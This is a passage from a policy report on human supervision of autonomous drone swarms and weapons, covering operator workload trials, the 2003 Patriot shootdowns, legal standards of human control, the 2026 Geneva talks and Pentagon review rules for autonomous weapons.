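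On the demonstration day, one commander had 91 real vehicles and later 30 simulated ones, and sent out 103 different vehicles during the shift. The largest real fleet, 140 vehicles, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatching software and passed on requests.

The second team, from Northrop Grumman, reported a higher ratio. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They cite earlier research that put the limit at eight to twelve robots, and credit the difference to commands that direct a whole group at once. But the ratio counts only the operator, who turned the mission set by a commander into orders for the swarm. An engineer monitored the vehicles and the network, and an operations officer and support staff looked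 after the machines in the field. The team divided the work into these five roles because each was about as much as one person could handle.

Both the machines and the network failed at times. On one windy day, Adams's team had network trouble for an hour and a half. Some older drones then began falling out of the sky, and the commander could not order the rest of that model home until position data returned. During another failure, which the commander later described as "flying blind," the data arrived at least half a minute late, but the commander kept giving orders.

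The commanders found it hardest to choose vehicles individually. The software sometimes assigned real and simulated drones to the same task, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The fan-out formula predicts this difficulty, because interaction time rises sharply when a person can no longer give one order to a whole group.

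None of these decisions involved lethal force. Printed tags stood for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the vehicles looked up what each tag represented, so the commander never had to judge whether a person on a screen was a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects would probably produce more errors and might increase the workload. A supervisor approving attacks would need live video, which they had found of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the connection unreliable. The trials are good evidence that a trained person with helpers can keep about 100 vehicles busy, but almost no evidence that the same person could properly approve 100 attacks.

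### When the fleet changes size

A fleet in combat also loses vehicles and gains replacements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

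When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy barely changed. But after a reduction of two, people tended to report at least as much effort as when the number stayed the same, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger group. Changes of eight drones had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell after increases and improved after decreases.

The participants were members of the public, and the researchers note that software could do most of this monitoring. The result is still relevant to shift changes and emergencies, because a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's vehicles may perform worse than one who built up to the same number gradually. The researchers also warn against looking for a universal limit, since the number one person can manage depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

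### The Patriot shootdowns

Even a supervisor with few machines and enough time can accept their recommendations too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. People also become less vigilant when they watch a system that rarely requires intervention. American Patriot crews showed both problems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on April 2, killing three aircrew. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, the system had classified the Tornado as a radar-hunting missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American units fired on eleven targets with Patriot during the invasion, so the two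 aircraft made up 18 per cent of them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a very small error rate could produce a fatal mistake, as with the harmless ships in a busy strait.

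The crews also lacked information that might have changed their minds. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be almost cut off from other units. According to The Register (2004), British investigators described the troops who shot down the Tornado as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

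Hawley puts much of the responsibility on people who made decisions years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crews, without properly checking whether people could do it. Tests showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army did not cover this in its training. Crews practised routines more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its air defence culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

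These crews made only eleven engagements in about a month, and they were not supervising a swarm. Giving each person fewer machines would not have corrected what the Army had taught them about the software.

Better software can make automation bias harder to avoid. When most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of the strait, a supervisor soon learns to doubt them. Once a second check has removed nearly all the false alarms, a supervisor who approves every remaining one will almost always be right, and can get into the habit of approving them without looking.

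Neither the OFFSET trials nor Hunt's studies tested this tendency, because the researchers did not give people wrong target recommendations and check whether people rejected them. Testing this with trained crews under time pressure would be more useful for weapons policy than another demonstration with a larger swarm.

### Approving a mission instead of each strike

Human-in-the-loop oversight of thousands of autonomous systems is mathematically possible with enough supervisors, although an opinion article in Defense One calls it "a mathematical impossibility". If 1,000 machines each presented one target in ten minutes and each decision took 30 seconds, 50 supervisors could make all the decisions, provided that they were never idle and their links worked. One person could not do this, and 50 supervisors would be a lot for a force that bought the machines partly to need fewer people.

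The usual reply is that people should approve a mission, an area and a class of targets, and let the machines select the individual targets. A commander might authorise 100 drones to attack landing craft in one stretch of water for two hours. The number of approvals would depend on the number of missions, not the number of machines. Planners could consult lawyers and intelligence officers before launch, and nobody would have to review a queue of pictures during the attack. An hour of planning for 100 drones is 36 seconds per drone, six times what the single supervisor had.

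But the planners spend that hour before anyone has seen the targets. They have to describe a landing craft well enough for software to tell it from a small ferry, and a bad description would affect all 100 drones. A supervisor who checked each picture might catch the first error before the second drone attacked.

The OFFSET trials offer limited evidence on both sides. Prepared plans added little to the commanders' workload, since starting one took only a few actions. But one commander reported great anxiety at the start of a mission, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The commander also had no real way to amend the plan as new threats appeared, so had to respond with separate orders.

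An attack still needs supervision after the mission is approved. Someone has to notice if a ferry enters the area or a ceasefire begins, and be able to communicate with the drones to stop them. People tend to become less vigilant when they are watching for a rare event during a mission that is otherwise going to plan. Mission approval therefore solves the problem of too many decisions, but makes each remaining decision more important. Whether mission approval is legally or morally sufficient is a separate question.

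### What the remedies cost

Commanders who want a person to examine targets during an attack have several options. The table applies them to the example of 100 targets in ten minutes, with 30 seconds for each decision.

| Arrangement | Decisions made in ten minutes | What happens to the other targets |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no answer means attack | 20 | The machines attack 80 that nobody has examined |
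| One supervisor, no answer means no attack | 20 | The machines leave 80 alone |
| One supervisor, attacks limited to two a minute | 20 | 80 wait for up to 40 more minutes |
| One supervisor, targets in groups of five | 20, covering all 100 | None are left, but each gets an average of six seconds |
| Five supervisors, never idle | 100 | None are left |

Adding supervisors would preserve the most human judgement, but filling five posts around the clock takes about 25 people, and a sixth or seventh post would be needed to cope when targets arrive in bunches. The supervisors also have to coordinate. When Adams's two commanders shared the swarm, they divided the town between them. One felt that this reduced the workload, and that commander's scores stayed out of the overload range. The other felt busier because of the extra talking and having to work out whose orders had caused what. Chandarana,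 Shyr and Tyson (2023) note in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* that many questions remain open about how several operators would share a pool of drones.

Grouped approvals save time when the targets really are alike, such as five landing craft sailing together. Unlike mission approval, they let a person see the actual targets before approving them. However, if the software mistakenly includes a ferry in the group, a supervisor who glances at five similar outlines may miss it, and the grouping itself makes the ferry look as though it belongs there.

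Limiting the rate of attack gives the supervisor time to think but sacrifices the surprise and simultaneous arrival that make large numbers effective. At two launches a minute, the sixteen small vessels in the earlier salvo example would need eight minutes to fire, and they win only if their missiles arrive together. It would be better to limit the rate of target decisions than the rate of launches. The supervisor could approve the four target ships in two minutes and then let all sixteen vessels fire together, although a ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 1.2 kilometres in that time.

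Default refusal, under which a machine may not attack if nobody answers its request, needs no extra staff. If 4 per cent of the proposed targets were wrong, allowing attacks without an answer would lead to about three wrong attacks among the 80 that nobody had examined. Default refusal would prevent these, but it would also let many real enemies escape. If the machines were LUCAS drones that could neither wait nor return, the force would lose 80 of them, worth $2.8 million, without hitting anything. An enemy could make this worse by using decoys to fill the supervisor's queue.

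That drawback is acceptable for most planned attacks, but holding fire until a person approves is dangerous for a ship defending itself against missiles, because the crew could die if approval comes late. A navy could require approval before its drones attack and still let a close-in gun fire automatically at incoming missiles.

Better screens can help with any of these arrangements. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, explains that many existing systems split information among camera feeds, maps and panels of readings, so operators struggle to form one picture of the fleet. Adams's team used symbols to show each vehicle's battery, connection and current task, and hid less important objects. Operators often still need to inspect a single vehicle to find a fault, which limits how much detail a display can hide. If a new screen cuts the time per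 target from 30 seconds to 15, a commander can have the supervisor look at each target more carefully or supervise twice as many machines.

A better screen will not help a supervisor who expects the software to be right. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control and, in a passage Hawley quotes, for training in confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises". For drone crews, that would mean exercises in which some recommended targets are wrong and instructors record how many of those the crew rejects. Such exercises take time and make crews slower to approve good targets, but they would show a commander how many machines a particular crew can supervise before it stops catching mistakes.

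## What counts as human control over the use of force

A commander can approve a mission and let software pick the individual targets without deciding to hit any particular ship. Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough human control. Most accept the same rules on attack but disagree about how closely a person has to apply them to each strike.

### The rules for any attack

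The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as rules for any use of force, with or without artificial intelligence. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality means that they must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions include doing what is feasible to check the target and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules.

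The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest written version of the rules of distinction and proportionality. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts both rules as binding customary law.

Recognition software can help with distinction, but proportionality also requires a value judgement. Suppose two fishermen are working beside an enemy transport ship. An attacker might lawfully accept the risk to them if the ship is carrying 500 soldiers to an invasion beach, but might not if it is going home empty. The ship looks much the same on camera in both cases, so someone would still have to decide what sinking it was worth, even if the software recognised it perfectly.

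### Judgment, control or a ban

US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person has to study the conditions in the area and choose to send the weapon, which may then act on its own. Nobody has to steer it or confirm each shot, so all the human judgment may come before launch.

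This flexibility is useful because one fixed rule could hardly suit both a ship's close-in gun, which has seconds to stop a missile, and a strike drone that can fly for hours. But the word "appropriate" rules out very little by itself, and much depends on the officials who review each weapon.

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a stricter standard. It argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals is not really in control. Many diplomats adopted the phrase without agreeing on a definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

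A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the reasons people have for and against an attack. For example, if a ferry's arrival beside the target is a good reason to hold fire, the drone should hold fire. A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who helped to design or use it understands what it can do and can answer morally for its effects.

The "system" here includes people as well as machines. If a drone cannot recognise a ferry, the system may still meet the tracking condition if an operator can see the ferry and has a working link to the drone. Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike, and having a person fire the weapon is not enough to satisfy them. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had crews, but the Army had not taught them how the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. It is hard to find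 anyone who both understood the fault and took part in the decision to fire.

The weakness of this account is that no weapon responds to every human reason, and the two conditions do not specify how much response is enough. An inspector could check a time limit far more easily than whether a weapon meets these conditions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) prefers rules that are easier to check, because it is difficult to anticipate and limit what an autonomous weapon will do. It wants states to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any others whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it proposes limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also proposes supervision by people who can intervene in time.

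ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for part of this. It would ban any lethal autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. A soldier can be wounded or surrender within moments, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking people the law protects. The proposed text would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying troops, which is a military objective only because of its use and may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon reaches it.

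That restriction would matter in a war over Taiwan, where China might use civilian car ferries to carry its army. A ferry full of tanks is a lawful target, but not a military objective by nature, so a person would have to select it. This could slow Taiwan's defence against part of the invasion fleet, but it would be very hard for software to distinguish that ferry from a sister ship full of passengers.

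### Does mass defeat control?

US policy sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons one person may launch. Critics can argue that large launches make human control impossible:

1. An attack is lawful only if somebody judges distinction, proportionality and precautions in the circumstances of that attack.
2. A person who approves the launch of hundreds of weapons cannot foresee those circumstances.
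3. So nobody makes the judgement.

The first premise is right that judgement is needed but vague about when. The law refers to the harm attackers expect and the advantage they anticipate, so attackers must judge in advance, using the information they have. One attack can also include many shots. For example, gunners who shell an enemy battery behind a hill do not assess each shell separately.

However, the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, and people with no view of the target and no contact with the weapon cannot tell that the attack is unlawful. An early judgement is therefore much easier to defend if circumstances are unlikely to change before the strike, or if someone can still notice a change and stop the attack.

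The second premise concerns how well a commander can foresee the circumstances, which depends on the limits placed on the weapons. Suppose planners mark out a 10-by-10-kilometre square of sea, check that it contains no civilian vessels, and let drones hunt warships there for an hour. If civilian vessels arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per hour, the chance that none arrives within *t* hours is e^(−*at*). The table uses invented arrival rates and assumes that the software wrongly attacks 2 per cent of arriving civilian vessels.

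| | Open sea | Shipping lane |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vessels arriving in one square per hour | 0.01 | 6 |
| Chance that none arrives within an hour | 99% | 0.2% |
| Average number of wrong attacks in 50 squares, one hour each | 0.01 | 6 |

A time limit makes a great difference in the open sea, where the chance that the square stays free of civilians is 99 per cent for one hour but 62 per cent for two days. In the shipping lane, the chance is only 37 per cent even with a ten-minute limit. A smaller square also helps because fewer vessels cross it, but planners would need to know the enemy's position more precisely.

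The risk also grows with the number of attacks. If drones hunt in 50 open-sea squares at once, the chance that a civilian vessel enters at least one is 39 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single square. The commander can estimate this overall risk without knowing which square a vessel will enter. Some NATO states hold that attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which makes such an estimate more useful legally. But its accuracy depends on how well the planners understand the software. If all the drones share a fault, the real number of wrong attacks could be far higher than the average in the table.

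A narrow description of the target, such as one class of warship, makes distinction easier but does little to keep attacks proportionate. Suppose 100 drones attack 20 landing craft, and sinking 15 would end the landing. Sinking the sixteenth brings much less military advantage, so it justifies less risk to a fishing boat nearby. A commander could allow for this by capping the number of attacks, or by sending the drones in waves and reassessing between them, though this loses the benefit of all the drones arriving together.

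People can therefore still make the judgement in some large launches. Planners can make it beforehand if the attack is short, confined and aimed at targets that software can recognise. In a busier area, supervisors could make it during the attack if there were enough of them. The argument that nobody makes the judgement holds where the limits on the attack are loose and nobody is in contact with the weapons.

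Having more drones makes it more tempting to loosen the limits on their use. A commander with ten drones can send them against one formation that scouts have found. A commander with 1,000 may run out of known formations, and must then hold some drones back or give them a larger area, more time or a broader description of the target. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. It warns that swarms, AI in targeting and a loosening of constraints could erode existing limits. The temptation to loosen limits is a better objection to using drones in large numbers than the claim that control is impossible. A commander can divide 1,000 drones into 20 launches, each with its own planners, but will still have the same number of known targets.

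### Warships, ferries and surrender

The standards often lead to the same conclusion in easy cases and to different conclusions in harder ones. The table shows how they apply to drones that hunt warships without an operator selecting each target.

| Case | US policy | Meaningful human control | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships in open sea | Allowed after review, if a commander judges the launch lawful | Present if the commander understands the drones and sets suitable limits | Allowed within limits |
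| Warships among ferries and fishing boats | No specific ban, but the attack must obey the law of war | Absent unless the drones or their operators reliably spare civilian vessels | Contrary to the proposed limit on use near civilians |
| A ship surrenders after launch | No specific rule on recognising surrender | Tracking fails if the drones cannot recognise surrender and nobody can stop them | People must be able to intervene in time |

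On the open sea, drones can meet all three standards. The target is military by nature, few civilians are likely to appear, and a commander who knows how the drones work can set a short time limit. The Red Cross position would allow a weapon that kills 200 sailors on a warship but ban one that selects a single soldier, because software can recognise a warship much more reliably than it can tell whether a soldier is still fighting. The rule gives less protection to the sailors, some of whom may also be wounded.

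Using the same drones and software in a shipping lane is much harder to justify. In the earlier example of a busy strait, most of the software's alarms were false. A commander who knew this would break the law by letting the drones attack every vessel they flagged, even though US policy sets no numerical limit on errors. The commander could still use the drones lawfully if an operator had to confirm each target and the drones held fire when nobody answered. They would then be semi-autonomous weapons and would need a communications link, which the enemy might jam.

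Surrender is difficult to handle because it makes a correctly chosen target unlawful to attack. A warship can surrender by hauling down its flag, raising a white flag, stopping its engines and answering the attacker's signals, or sending its crew to the lifeboats. Software that identifies a ship by the shape of its hull may not detect any of these signs. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, were able to surrender to an uncrewed American aircraft because people on a battleship were watching its video.

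An ordinary missile cannot recognise surrender either, but it leaves the enemy less time to surrender. At 900 kilometres an hour, a missile covers 200 kilometres in about 13 minutes, while a drone as slow as a Shahed takes 65. A weapon that waits over an area for a day leaves far more time. The First Additional Protocol forbids attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having surrendered. If a commander who sends a drone with no camera link claims that nobody could see the enemy surrender, the obvious objection is that the commander chose a weapon that made seeing it impossible.

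In this case, the tracking condition for meaningful human control fails because the best reason to stop has no effect on the drones. The tracing condition may still hold if the commander understood this limitation and launched anyway. A link for recalling the drones would solve much of the problem if somebody were also watching the ship. Without a link, a short flight and a fixed end time reduce the chance that the enemy surrenders while the drones are on their way.

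### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

The United States argues that autonomy can spare civilians. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government said automated functions can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage. Russia's delegate made a similar claim in Geneva in September 2026. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has added that a machine does not fear for its life, so its designers can make it wait when a frightened soldier would shoot. This argument applies well to an attritable boat, because its commander can accept losing it while someone checks whether an approaching vessel is hostile.

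People can make terrible mistakes when deciding whether to fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A decision based on the recorded data might have saved the airliner. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian, and in the Patriot shootdowns the mistake began with the software.

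Ukrainian experience only partly supports the claim. Software guidance in the last stretch of flight reportedly made small drones far more likely to reach their targets, and so less likely to crash into something else. But pilots had already chosen the targets, so the improvement does not show how well software would choose them.

The AI company Anthropic took a more sceptical view in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was judging the general-purpose models available at the time. His judgement has less bearing on a narrow program that recognises ships, and newer models may do better.

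A fair test would compare the civilian harm from autonomous and human-directed attacks on similar targets in similar places. Laboratory accuracy is no substitute for that comparison. Even a lower error rate might not reduce the total harm if autonomy led to more attacks. For example, if 4 per cent of 100 human-directed attacks hit the wrong target, four go wrong, while a 1 per cent error rate across 1,000 software-directed attacks produces ten. Civilians would then suffer more under the software, unless the extra attacks shortened the war or replaced something worse.

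### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026.

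In early September 2026 an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work on a possible text. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, distinguished a particular formation that people have identified from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that selects its target from such a class falls within the definition. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction, so the tank formation that scatters after launch would be about as hard to classify under either definition.

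American and Russian diplomats weakened the text at the last moment. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that they forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the same newspaper report, adds that they also removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. The United States and Russia each brought around ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

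The wording about control is open to different readings. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked negotiators to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the September transcript, Turkey's delegate refers instead to "control and human judgment", and says Turkey does not take this to require constant, direct control throughout a weapon's use. That reading would allow a commander to approve a mission and let software choose targets within it.

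Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described the text as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

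The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia opposed new rules more strongly. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, the Russian delegate accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. He sees no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions.

China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention, by consensus, but it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2022 it described them as lethal systems that work without human intervention throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. A ban on weapons with all of those features would cover almost no drone that a military would want to buy.

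The conference ended early on November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft proposal still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The paper's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts of the final decision agree on the word "elaborate".

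Under that decision, experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and they did not commit to banning any weapon. Supporters of a treaty will need every state's agreement again at the end. The conference's Swiss president defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Agreeing to work on a text is a real change after years of discussion, but Russia and the United States gave up very little to reach that agreement.

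Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would then not need Russian or American consent. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and if they also stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the countries with the largest drone programmes.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

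The United States has promoted legally non-binding principles in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented a first version in February 2023 and issued the current one that November. States that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, train people to understand the limits of military AI, and be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. The declaration does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

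By November 27, 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its March 2026 briefing gives the same figure, which suggests that few, if any, states have endorsed it since. Russia and China were not among the 58. The declaration is therefore a standard mainly for the United States and its partners, and its effect depends on whether they put it into their own rules.

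The American rules are under revision. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some restrictions from the Biden administration (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). It allowed 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so the new version was due in early September, just as American diplomats were cutting similar safeguards from the Geneva text. Xinhua reports that the administration had not published it by late September.

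## How autonomous weapons are tested and approved

US policy does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon, so senior officials decide case by case. For example, a one-way attack drone might fly to an area 500 kilometres away, search for radar trucks and dive on the first one its software recognises. The US Department of Defense would class this drone as an autonomous weapon because the software picks the individual truck. The department's Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve such a drone twice before units can use it.

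### Two reviews for one drone

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. Before the drone is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises these officials.

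| Subject | What officials check before development | What they check before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and doctrine have confirmed this |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone watches for changes that could cause failures |
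| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Testers have assessed the drone in such conditions, and engineers can correct its software quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, officials also check that the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. For the radar drone, they would need to ask what it would do if an ambulance were parked beside the truck. The directive requires the research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none. Officials could therefore approve a drone that hits the wrong vehicle once in 100 attacks, or reject one that does so once in 1,000.

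A drone that a company developed with its own money would probably face only the second review, because the directive requires both reviews for weapons that the Pentagon will develop and then field. By the time officials first examine such a drone, the company may already have a factory running, which would make a refusal more expensive. Calling the drone a prototype does not avoid the review, because the directive counts a weapon as fielded once it is available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it.

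### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as long as nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. It also exempts weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, as some jammers do. The other exemptions are for human-supervised defensive weapons that target equipment. One covers weapons that protect staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles, and another covers weapons that protect uncrewed vessels and vehicles on operations.

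The exemption from senior review is broader for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels than for those that defend crewed ships. An automatic gun on a destroyer is exempt only if it defends against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in large numbers. The wording for uncrewed vessels has no such condition, so a supervised gun on a medium USV might be exempt even if it fired at a single slow boat. If a military boat counts as equipment when people are aboard, the gun could kill them without a senior official having reviewed the weapon. The gun would still need testing and a legal review. The exemption will cover more weapons as the Navy buys more uncrewed vessels.

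For cheap attack drones, the semi-autonomous exemption matters more. Tan describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. A drone can have most of the software for autonomous attack and still be exempt because of how its users intend to operate it. The Pentagon requires a written record of the decision to exempt a weapon, and commanders need approval to use it outside that exemption later, although they would be tempted to do so without approval if jamming cut the operator's link to the drone.

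Outsiders cannot judge how strict the senior reviews are. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced them, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through one. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had since done so, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The department still discloses little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop (2026). However, the Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon must report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

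### Waivers and a late update

When there is an urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. A waiver removes the need for their approvals, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

Congress tightened the rules in the defence act of December 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. They recommend that Congress also require a notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Otherwise, an emergency measure could continue for years with little scrutiny.

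An update of the directive was due in early September 2026 but was still not public late that month. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the update in June, also requires a further review every year. A law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but not the public. If the directive is revised annually, officials could approve a drone for development under one set of rules and for fielding under another.

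CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an update to the directive should go beyond drones and munitions and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The present directive covers only weapon systems. If a program at headquarters picked out 100 trucks and an operator accepted the whole list in a minute, the drones sent to hit them could count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. A wider definition would make that program subject to review, though it could also require reviews of ordinary mapping and intelligence software unless the Pentagon drew the boundary carefully.

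### What the lawyers review

Senior review is an American policy, but many more countries must review the legality of weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its expected use, not every possible misuse, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it.

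The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Directive 3000.09 applies that requirement to buying or modifying autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The reviewers must consider all applicable domestic and international law.

The radar drone's warhead and engine would be easy to review. Its recognition software is harder to review, because its legality depends on how often it mistakes other vehicles for radar trucks and how many civilians are nearby. The lawyers therefore need the test results, and may have to attach conditions to their approval, such as allowing the drone to be used in a desert with few roads but not in a city. The commander who launches the drone has to know about such a condition for it to protect anyone.

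Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result. A government that badly wants a weapon can therefore decide that it is lawful without any outside check. The review still forces engineers to answer a lawyer's questions before the weapon is used in war, while the design is still fairly cheap to change.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even if the radar drone attacks the right object in all 300 of its trials, it could still have a low failure rate. If *p* is the chance of a wrong attack in each trial, the chance of no wrong attacks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the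 same limit.

A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about 50 wrong attacks in 5,000 launches. That is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. A single wrong attack in the 300 trials would raise the limit to nearly 80. The table assumes that each trial uses up one drone costing about $35,000, the price of LUCAS.

| Trials with no wrong attack | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong attacks in 5,000 launches at that rate | Cost of the drones used |
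|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 | $1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | $10.5 million |
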